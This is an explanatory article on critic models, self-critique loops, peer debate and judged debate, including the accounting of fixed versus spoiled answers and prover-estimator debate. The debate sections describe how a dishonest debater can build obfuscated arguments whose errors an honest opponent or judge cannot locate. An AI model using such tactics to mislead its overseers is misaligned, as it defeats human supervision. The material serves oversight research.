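# Critic models that question a language model's uncertain claims: how critique and debate loops work, and whether they improve reliability

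## What a critique loop is and how its effect is measured

In a critique loop, one language model, the generator, writes an answer, and a critic looks for faults in it. The critic can be a second model or a separate call to the same model. The generator then revises its answer in response, and the cycle repeats until it meets a stopping rule, such as a limit of two rounds or a round in which the critic reports no faults. Developers build these loops because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. But criticism can also lead a generator to abandon a correct answer, so a loop improves reliability only if it removes more errors than it introduces.

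### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", "Paris" gets nearly all the probability, but other tokens get a little, and Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* notes that someone who asks often enough may eventually get "Rome". A token's probability reflects how well it continues the text, given the patterns the model learned in training, and a likely continuation is often true but can be false.

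Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this sort a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model can't work out a missing birthday from others because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They argue that later training does not fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores higher than abstaining.

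Current chatbots still make such errors, though less often than the birthday example might suggest. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in the summer of 2026. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes accurate answers to many of the questions, but also outdated and inconsistent ones. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the findings, includes two of the failures. One was a factual error, a statement that does not match the world. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The other was a logical error, a faulty conclusion drawn from sound inputs. On 4 August Gemini said 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact-checkers found that it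 had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the larger total included 1 August, so the result covered six months and a day.

A critic can catch Gemini's mistake by carefully checking the reasoning. But rereading won't reveal who became prime minister in July if the critic's training data end in the spring.

### The four steps, with an example

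A critique loop has four steps: choosing what to examine, questioning it, deciding whether it is wrong, and revising it. Many loops combine the first three in a single instruction. For example, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."

The following example and its lighthouse are invented. A user asks about the Carrow Head lighthouse, and the generator writes: "The lighthouse opened in 1874. Its tower stands 31 metres tall. It closed in 1969, after 85 years of service." Suppose both dates and the height are right. The third claim is then wrong, because 1874 to 1969 is 95 years.

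The loop can first send the critic either all of the text or only the doubtful parts, which it identifies with a confidence signal (any number that estimates how likely a piece of text is to be correct, such as a token probability). Here the tokens "31" and "85" had low probabilities, so the loop sends the critic the height and the length of service, but not the opening year. The critic then generates questions about how 85 follows from the dates and what supports 31 metres.

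The critic then decides whether to report a fault. For the length of service, it does the subtraction, gets 95 and correctly reports a fault. For the height, it has no calculation to do and no source to check, but it reports that 31 is probably a slip for 41. This is a false alarm, meaning that the critic has reported a fault that doesn't exist. The generator then accepts both objections and revises the answer to give a tower of 41 metres and 95 years of service. Two of the three claims are right both before and after the loop.

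In practice, critique can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Huang and colleagues show both outcomes with two school arithmetic problems they gave to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. In the first, a host buys gift bags for 16 invited guests, a quarter of whom won't come. The model subtracted the absent guests twice and answered $18. When told to find problems with its answer, it corrected this to $24. In the second, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, buying them at four for $5. The model correctly answered $75, but when given the same instruction, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed to a wrong answer. The instruction implies that there are problems to find, which may have contributed to this error.

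A search would have exposed the false alarm about the tower. External feedback is information that the generator did not have when it wrote, such as a search result, a program's output or the known answer. It can reduce errors substantially without eliminating them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases Claude still cited real sources that did not support its claims. Chatbots can also fail to use correct sources that are available online. When Full Fact (2026) asked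 chatbots about fake images and false claims in circulation, several models repeated misinformation even after the charity had published articles on it.

### Who criticises whom

In self-critique, one model acts as both generator and critic, as GPT-3.5 did in the yogurt example. This needs no second system, but the critic has the same gaps in knowledge that led to the error.

A separate critic may have different gaps from the model that wrote the draft. Microsoft lets early-access users of Researcher, its agent for compiling reports, have a GPT model write the draft and Claude, a model from a rival company, review it before delivery.

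In peer debate, several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. No model has the fixed role of critic, and the final answer comes from the group.

In judged debate, two models argue opposite sides and a human or model judge decides between them. No one has to revise an answer, so the experiment must test whether the judge reaches the right verdict more often with the debate than without it, instead of counting corrected answers.

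Judged debate is the oldest of these ideas in the AI supervision literature. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques that helped people find flaws in summaries. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own responses according to a written list of principles.

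### The four outcomes of a revision

Anyone who knows the right answers can sort each revision into one of four groups. The counts below come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which asked 29 models to reconsider their answers without external feedback. The first model answered yes/no questions about short passages (BoolQ), and the second solved school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

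| Before and after revision | Effect on accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B, 3,270 reading questions | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,319 arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | Raises it | 122 | 381 |
| Right to wrong | Lowers it | 159 | 44 |
| Right both times | None | 2,762 | 186 |
| Wrong both times | None | 227 | 708 |

Revision cost the larger model 37 answers on balance, or 1.1 percentage points, and gained the smaller one 337, or 25.5 points. Yet both models repaired the same share of their wrong answers, 35%. This share is the fix rate. The harm rate, the share of right answers that revision spoils, was actually worse for the model that gained: 19.1% against 5.4%. It simply had few right answers to lose. (The names vary: Zhang writes of recovery and harm, *Correction and Corruption* (2026) of the two rates in its title.)

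Part of the large gain may come from the second pass correcting first answers that were badly formatted or low-effort, rather than from detecting mistakes. The smaller model started at 17.4% on a test where GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023, and Zhang's scoring counts a missing answer as wrong.

Measuring only overall accuracy can also hide how many answers a loop corrects and how many it makes wrong. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 criticised and revised its answers to a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. Accuracy only moved from 35.0% to 34.5%, but 12.75% of all the answers went from wrong to right and 13.25% went from right to wrong.

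For longer answers, the measured effect also depends on whether the answer is graded as a whole or claim by claim. Grading the whole lighthouse answer shows no change, because it was wrong both before and after revision, even though the revision corrected one claim, made another wrong and left a third correct.

### What a fair test requires

A critique loop calls the model several times, and several attempts usually beat one even without criticism. The natural baseline is therefore a majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency. It draws several independent answers from the model and takes the most common one. An equal-compute comparison gives the loop and the baseline the same number of samples or tokens, so any remaining difference comes from how each method uses them.

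The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate GSM8K problems, using nine responses per problem. Debate scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 88.2% for a majority vote over nine samples. GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but any gain measured against a single answer might also be matched by a vote. Stav and colleagues found that revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's score from 78.6% to 92.7% on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. They did not test sampling, so it is unclear whether a vote would have done as well.

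Voting requires answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, and if each answer makes three claims about a lighthouse, a different set of answers may form the majority on each claim.

A fair test must also run the loop without access to the right answer. Some early experiments stopped revising once the answer was correct. This made the harm rate zero by construction, because no right answer could be changed, and it counted every lucky second guess as a correction. With this stopping rule, Huang and colleagues saw GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rise from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of self-critique. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that merely telling five models whether their first answer was correct raised accuracy by 1.1 to 7.4 points over ordinary self-reflection.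 Much of the gain came from right answers that the models no longer changed; they kept between 97% and 99.9% of them.

A critique loop can also appear to help because its feedback supplies instructions missing from the first prompt. In one test of Self-Refine, a self-critique method, the task was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say "all", and the loop raised coverage from 44% to 67%, largely by pointing out missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before any criticism, and the loop lowered it to 75.1%. By the same reasoning, if the critic has a search engine, the baseline generator should have one too.

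### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical work assumes how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones, then derives the conditions under which revision must help or hurt. It cannot supply these rates for an actual model, but prompting experiments can measure them by running critique loops on existing models. If an experiment compares the loop only with a single answer, it cannot separate the effect of criticism from the effect of another attempt. Separating them requires a comparison with a method that uses the same amount of compute without criticism.

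Measurement studies test whether confidence signals are low where the errors are. Even if they are, a loop built on those signals may not work because, as Zhang points out, a model may be unsure of an answer and still be wrong after a second pass. Intervention experiments therefore apply the critic only to the uncertain text and check the final answers.

Training experiments change the critic, the generator or both, and can show that a model learns to criticise better, at least on problems like those in its training. Experiments with judges test whether a critique or debate helps the judge decide correctly, even when no answer changes. Reports from working systems cover mathematical proofs, code and long documents in real use, but companies that build a critic into a product seldom publish how the product performs without it.

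## Theory: when criticism should help and when it should not

The fix rate and the harm rate determine what a critique loop does to accuracy. Suppose a generator answers a share p of questions correctly. The loop spoils a share h of those right answers, which leaves p(1 − h). It also corrects a share g of the wrong answers, which adds (1 − p)g. Accuracy after the loop is therefore

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

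and the loop helps only if (1 − p)g is larger than ph. This condition shows how good a critic has to be, and the requirement gets much stricter as generators improve.

### How good the critic has to be

Each rate is the product of two others. A loop fixes a wrong answer if the critic reports a fault and the generator then finds the right answer, so g is the detection rate times the repair rate. It spoils a right answer if the critic raises a false alarm and the generator switches to a wrong answer, so h is the false-alarm rate times the spoiling rate. (This assumes that the generator changes its answer only when the critic objects.)

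A hypothetical critic flags 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. The generator fixes half of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 60% of the flagged right ones. The share of all wrong answers that get fixed, g, is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the share of all right answers that get spoiled, h, is 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. If the generator starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000, the critic flags 120 of the 200 wrong answers and 120 of the 800 right ones. The generator fixes 60 of those wrong answers but spoils 72 of those right ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78.8%, even though the critic is four times as likely to flag a wrong answer as a right one.

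The table varies one thing at a time from this starting case.

| Case, per 1,000 answers | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy before and after | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 72 | 80% to 78.8% | 50% |
| False alarms on 10% of right answers | 60 | 48 | 80% to 81.2% | 60% |
| Better generator | 15 | 85.5 | 95% to 87.95% | 17% |
| Critic sees only the 30% of answers that hold 75% of the errors | 45 | 13.5 | 80% to 83.15% | 80% |

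Cutting the false-alarm rate from 15% to 10% turns a small loss into a small gain. A more accurate generator pushes the result back toward a loss. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 answers include only 50 errors to catch and 950 right answers the critic could wrongly flag, so about five in six alarms are false. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

Equivalently, criticism helps when the critic's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate exceeds p/(1 − p) times the spoiling rate divided by the repair rate. For the 80% generator this threshold is 4.8. The invented critic's ratio is 4 with the higher false-alarm rate and 6 with the lower one, so it helps only with the lower one. For the 95% generator the threshold is 22.8, so a critic that detects 60% of errors must raise false alarms on no more than about 2.6% of right answers. The same critic can therefore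 help one generator and harm a more accurate one.

The last row of the table shows the case for gating, which means calling the critic only when a confidence signal is low. Suppose the signal picks out 300 answers, including 150 of the 200 errors. The generator is right on only half of these, so the loop helps as long as g exceeds h. The other 700 answers are 93% right, and sending them to the critic would fix 15 wrong answers but spoil 58.5 right ones. However, gating also keeps the 50 confident errors in this group from being reviewed, so even a perfect critic could not raise overall accuracy above 95%.

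This calculation assumes that the critic and the generator perform as well on doubtful answers as on the rest, which may not be true. Doubtful answers are probably harder to repair, and a generator that was unsure of a right answer may give it up more easily. In the example, g could fall from 0.30 to just above 0.09 before gating stopped helping, but only experiments that apply the critic to uncertain text can show how much performance drops in real models.

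Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same accounting rule under different names. Their "Confidence Level" is 1 − h, the share of right answers that a model keeps, and their "Critique Score" is g. They found that changing the prompt usually raises one score and lowers the other. When they asked Llama3-8B the same school arithmetic problems a second time, it fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and changed 8.3% of its right ones to wrong, and accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. A prompt that pushed the model to find errors raised the fix rate to 47.9%, but it also raised the harm rate to 22.3%. By the accounting rule, accuracy would then have fallen to about 69%.

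A more suspicious critic detects more errors but also raises more false alarms. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the critic has to get better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, and changing the tone of the prompt is unlikely to achieve that.

### Repeating the loop

If one round helps, it is natural to try another. Suppose the loop reconsiders every answer in every round, and g and h stay the same throughout. Then accuracy moves towards

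g/(g + h)

wherever it started. At this level the loop spoils exactly as many answers as it fixes. Each round closes a share g + h of the remaining gap, so after t rounds the distance from the limit is (1 − g − h)^t times what it was at the start.

The limit is also the break-even point for a single round, which raises a generator's accuracy if it starts below the limit and lowers it if it starts above. For the invented critic, the limit is 0.30/0.39, or 76.9%, so a generator that starts at 80% falls to 78.8% after one round, 78.1% after two and 77.6% after three. With fewer false alarms, the limit rises to 0.30/0.36, or 83.3%, and the same generator slowly improves.

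Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions, though not in every combination. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the results over five actual rounds. When they altered Llama3-8B's starting answers to set its initial accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was always about the same. With the prompt "Are you sure?", the limit for arithmetic problems was below the model's starting accuracy, and accuracy fell towards it.

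If h is zero, as in the early experiments that stopped revising once an answer was correct, the limit is 100% for any fix rate above zero.

The assumption of constant rates may not hold if some wrong answers are easier to fix than others. Suppose that 100 of 200 wrong answers each have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round, the other 100 have no chance, and no correct answers become wrong. The first round fixes 60 answers, or 30% of the total. At a constant rate, the second round would fix another 42, but only 40 fixable answers remain, and the loop fixes 24 of them. The fix rate falls to 17%, and half of the original errors will never be fixed. In the 2025 experiments, the rates barely changed between rounds for Llama3-8B, but the model saw only its latest answer before being asked the question again. A generator that can read the whole history of objections may behave differently, and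 the experiments did not include loops with external feedback.

The stopping rule also affects whether critique helps. Many loops stop when the critic reports no fault, so later rounds examine only the answers that the critic flagged. In the starting case above, the critic flags 240 answers in the first round, and only 108 of these are right after revision. A second round fixes about 40 of the flagged answers and spoils about 10, which raises overall accuracy from 78.8% to 81.8%. Accuracy is then higher than before any critique, although the first round had lowered it. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the critic's second judgement as independent of its first. A critic that wrongly objected to an answer once may well object to it again.

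### Why peer debate need not raise accuracy

In peer debate, the models' answers to one another serve as the criticism. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this exchange in which debate does not make the average participant more accurate.

To illustrate the idea, suppose each model has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. It answers the question by drawing a ball at random, then puts the ball back. Once all the models have answered, each adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for every answer given, including its own. If five models each start with three balls for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, each has a 75% chance of being right. On average, 3.75 of their five answers are right. Each urn then holds nine balls, of which an average of 6.75 are for the right answer, so the average chance of being right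 is still 75%.

Any particular debate can drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected share of right balls never changes. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In terms of the accounting rule, the answers that debate fixes and the answers that it spoils cancel out on average. (The formal version uses a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters play the part of the ball counts.)

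Voting, by contrast, does help in this model. If five models are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove a more general result for N voters and K possible answers, where the right answer is the most likely one and leads the runner-up by a margin Δ. If N is larger than K/Δ², the vote is right with a probability of at least

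1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

which approaches 1 as N grows, even if each voter is right less than half the time. This guarantee covers only large groups. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, it requires more than 100 voters. And if a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the group more certain to choose it.

The martingale result concerns the average model, and the group's vote can get worse even while that average stays the same. In the urn example, a vote taken after one round of debate is right 86.7% of the time, down from 89.6% before the debate. All five models have added the same five balls, so they now tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of them share.

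The proof requires each model's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the models it receives answers from. This condition holds if the models are identical and all exchange answers with one another. It can fail if the models differ in ability, or if three models are connected in a line, so that the two at the ends receive answers only from the middle one. Even if the models differ, the combined share of balls for the right answer stays constant on average, as long as all the models exchange answers and their urns hold equal numbers of balls.

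A more important assumption is that every answer counts the same, whatever reasons come with it. An urn can't represent a model that changes its answer because it sees that another model's reasoning is sound. Supporters of debate hope for this kind of change, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Debate will raise accuracy if sound arguments persuade models more often than unsound ones, and lower it if fluent mistakes are more persuasive. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful debate, but someone who expects debate to help should be able to explain why correct arguments would persuade models more often than incorrect ones.

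Choi and colleagues also tested real models. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered questions from seven tests covering arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and other subjects. A majority vote on their first answers averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 72.1% for a single model and 73.8% for the best debate set-up. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote averaged 72.4%, a single model 62.0% and the best debate set-up 69.9%. Debate scored lower than the vote even though it used several times as many model calls.

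Debate scored higher than voting on some tests. On professional medicine, Qwen's debates scored between 80.5% and 81.6% and voting scored 79.4%, but the largest gap is six questions out of 272. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the tests, debate and voting scored within about 1.5 points of each other.

The researchers also found that the way software extracts final answers can reverse the result. When they used an extraction method from earlier work on Qwen's answers to school arithmetic problems, debate beat voting 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, voting beat debate 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate may therefore have come from formatting.

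Their evidence for the martingale itself is weaker, and real debates may sometimes lower accuracy. They describe the debating models' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, and on several tests it is. But on formal logic, Qwen's average fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, though chance could explain some of this drop because the test has only 126 questions. On arithmetic, Qwen alone scored 81.4%, but the average in the first round of debate was 54.0%, so the first exchange of answers may have lowered accuracy in a way the curves don't show.

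Finally, the researchers changed the debate to favour correct answers. In one version, a model that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This sets the harm rate to zero, and average accuracy rose to about 83%, well above the vote, but the method requires knowing the right answer. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead. One let models keep an answer that agreed with the majority, and the other had them adopt the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their average accuracy reached at most 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

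### Judged debate as a game

Judged debate needs a different theory because fix and harm rates don't apply to it. The question is whether a judge who can't solve a problem alone can still tell which debater is right.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei argued in 2018 that the judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument. Suppose one debater gives the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and the opponent says it is wrong. The first debater states the intermediate result after step 512. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, the first debater states the result in the middle of that half, and so on. After ten halvings they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

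*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One debater writes a large software change and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

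The formal claim is that a judge whose time grows only polynomially with the size of the question can decide any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that also grows only polynomially, however long it takes. Similarly, a computer might have to search an enormous number of lines of play to work out which player can force a win from a position in a board game. But if two perfect players play on from that position, a spectator who knows only the rules can see who wins.

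This result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, because an honest debater must be able to find the false step, however hard that is.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate in front of human judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for the honest debater to find. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for it.

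Prime numbers provide an example. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, splits its possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims about the ranges is false. Both debaters can know this, because fast tests reveal whether a number is prime without finding its factors. But to point to the false claim, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no one knows how to do that efficiently for numbers of this size. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest one splits it into ten more, and the chance of finding the error falls with each round.

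The judge can't reject every argument of this form, because an honest debater could make the same ten claims if x were prime. The opponent would then fail to find a false claim because none exists, and the judge couldn't tell this debate from the one in which x isn't prime.

This affects critics outside formal debates too. A critic may have good reason to think a long answer contains a mistake but be unable to say where it is. If the rules reward only specific objections, that knowledge goes unused.

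One option is to give up zooming in. In earlier work on "doubly-efficient debate", Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras required the debater to write out the full argument in steps that a human could check. An honest debater with limited computing power can then win. But in the software example, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and much of the appeal of debate was that nobody had to do this.

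### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues still narrow the debate to one subclaim at a time, but change the critic's job. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim down further, and in the last round a human judges a subclaim directly.

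The prover receives a reward proportional to the size of the estimator's error if it correctly identifies the error's direction, and a penalty if it gets the direction wrong. Before the last round, the protocol measures the error by checking whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier one. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches one sampled according to the estimator's initial probability.

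An argument may have ten subclaims that a human can check, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. In this example, exactly one is false, and neither debater can identify it. The estimator states that the conclusion is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. Betting that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. The prover has hidden the error so well that it can't find the error either, so it can't exploit the estimator's uncertainty about which subclaim is false.

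But the same strategy can defeat a good argument. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can still give each one a 90% probability and state that exactly one is false. The prover can challenge any of these estimates as too low, but it gains only 0.1, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion.

The protocol therefore works best for arguments in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The researchers call an argument ρ-stable if a doubt of at most ε about each subclaim creates a doubt of at most ρε about the conclusion. For a chain of ten necessary steps, ρ is 10, so a 2% doubt about each step can add up to 20%. In one of their examples, the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4 however many studies there are, so a 2% doubt about each adds up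 to at most 8%.

The main theorem covers questions that have a proof whichever answer is correct, where the proof can be split over d levels into pieces that a human can judge correctly. It has one part about honest provers and another about dishonest ones.

An honest prover wins if its argument is ρ-stable and it can answer every subclaim correctly. Its expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level down. An estimator that starts with a false probability must either maintain it until a human judges it or contradict its earlier numbers, and the penalty for being caught exceeds its earlier gains.

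For any dishonest prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. This bound does not require stable arguments. A prover with a fragile argument loses even if its answer is true, so the protocol may reject good arguments but should not reward bad ones. If the conditions for honest provers hold on nearly all questions, and the prover commits to a strategy before the estimator plays its best response, the prover does best by answering almost all questions correctly.

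These guarantees are averages over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual debate wrong. They also depend on the underlying human judgements being correct. The researchers list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved.

Another weakness is that the theorem proves a suitable estimator exists without giving a practical way to build one. The proof starts with an estimator that considers all combinations of subclaims equally likely. It adjusts the estimator's probabilities whenever the prover's behaviour reveals that they differ from the truth, and it needs only a limited number of adjustments. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that debate is meant to settle, so training would have to find the estimator some other way.

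The estimator's computing needs are modest only when each round has few subclaims. The bound on its size relative to the prover includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. For the ten subclaims above, that factor is about a billion. The paper does not prove that an estimator this large is necessary, so a smarter construction might need less.

Stability also determines how much a model could learn from each debate. With three levels, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. A long mathematical proof is close to the worst case because one false step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

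The first version of the theorem used a definition of stability that made the main result wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

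## Prompting experiments: questioning factual claims

A critic can check a factual claim by turning it into questions and comparing the answers with the claim. Suppose the generator writes that the Carrow Head lighthouse closed in 1969. The critic can generate questions that restate the claim (when did it close?), test something that follows from it (was it still operating in 1972?) or request evidence (which record gives the date?).

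In most experiments, a prompt tells the critic to write questions but doesn't specify their wording. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a more mechanical procedure for checking models' explanations of their answers. The procedure splits an explanation into subject-predicate-object triples, then produces yes/no questions and the replies that would agree with the explanation. Any other reply counts as an inconsistency.

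The critic also needs a set of verdicts to choose from. *JointCQ* (2025) uses "correct", "hallucinated" and "unverifiable". An "unverifiable" label could have prevented the false alarm about the lighthouse's height, because the critic had nothing to check the 31 metres against.

### Cross-examination

In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), a critic questions a generator as a lawyer questions a witness, looking for answers that contradict the original statement. One example starts from the false claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera.

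1. The critic receives the claim and writes questions, such as who the Greek god of marriage is and whether Hera has any connection with marriage.
2. The generator answers them. It names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as a goddess of marriage, childbirth and family.
3. The critic reads the answers and asks for more about Hymenaeus. It can keep asking follow-up questions for up to five turns.
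4. The critic rules on the claim, in this case rejecting it. If it gives no clear ruling, the researchers count that as a rejection.

They tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four sets: LAMA (fill-in-the-blank facts), TriviaQA (trivia), Natural Questions (real users' queries) and PopQA (facts phrased as questions). The models were GPT-3, ChatGPT and LLaMA-7B, all now obsolete. The table shows results for GPT-3 in both roles. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method rejected.

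| Method | Precision across the four sets | Recall across the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ask "Are you sure?" | 75–80% | 18–23% |
| Allow "I don't know" | 43–61% | 38–46% |
| Allow "I don't know", with worked examples | 70–77% | 38–58% |
| Reject claims with low token probability | 39–61% | 70–86% |
| One cross-examination | 71–82% | 65–70% |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 79–83% | 71–78% |

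With ChatGPT in both roles, three examinations reached a precision of 82–87% and a recall of 76–84%.

These figures also give the false-alarm rate. GPT-3 was right on 79.8% of the LAMA questions, so three examinations must have flagged 78% of its false claims and only about 5% of its true ones. The critic was therefore about 16 times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one, well above the ratio of 4.8 needed for criticism to help the hypothetical generator that was 80% accurate. On PopQA, where GPT-3 was right only 43.9% of the time, the critic flagged about 20% of true claims. Cohen and colleagues measured only detection and did not ask the generator to revise its claims, so the experiment gives no fix rate or harm rate.

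They also did not compare methods at equal compute. An examination took six or seven questions on average, while most of the baselines needed one or two calls.

The paper credits much of the performance to follow-up questions. Without them, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. But the 78.0 came from three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, follow-ups added only 0.2 to 3.9 points across the four sets, and most of the gain came from voting.

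In a hand-checked sample of false claims that the critic had accepted, the generator had also answered the critic's questions falsely in about 80% of cases. For example, the generator claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and gave the same answer when the critic asked how many it has.

### Answering without sight of the draft

In cross-examination, the generator can see its original claim while it answers. This makes a false claim harder to expose, because language models tend to repeat what is already in their context. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced Chain-of-Verification, a self-critique method that addresses this by hiding the draft from the model while it answers.

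The model writes a draft, writes questions that check its facts, answers them and then rewrites the draft to match the answers. In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When the model checks their birthplaces, it answers that Clinton was born in Chicago and Bloomberg in Boston, and the final list omits them both.

The researchers compared several ways of answering the questions. In the "joint" version, the model writes questions and answers in a single pass with the draft in view. In the "factored" version, each question goes into a separate prompt that contains neither the draft nor the other answers. Another version adds a prompt asking the model to compare each answer with the draft before rewriting it.

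They tested these on biographies written by Llama 65B, an early open model, and scored them with an automated fact-checker. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% in the draft to 60.8% with the joint version, 63.7% with the factored version and 71.4% with the explicit comparison. The biographies also got shorter, from 16.6 facts in the draft to 12.3 with the explicit comparison. Multiplying these figures suggests that the explicit comparison cut false facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while true facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

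The loss of correct answers was larger on 56 questions that asked for lists of people in a given profession born in a given city. The best version cut false names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but it also cut true names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Separate questions can help because a model may know a fact that it fails to use in a longer answer. About 17% of the names in Llama's lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. The two figures measure different tasks, and the method relies on the fact that it is easier to say where a named politician was born than to think of politicians born in a particular city.

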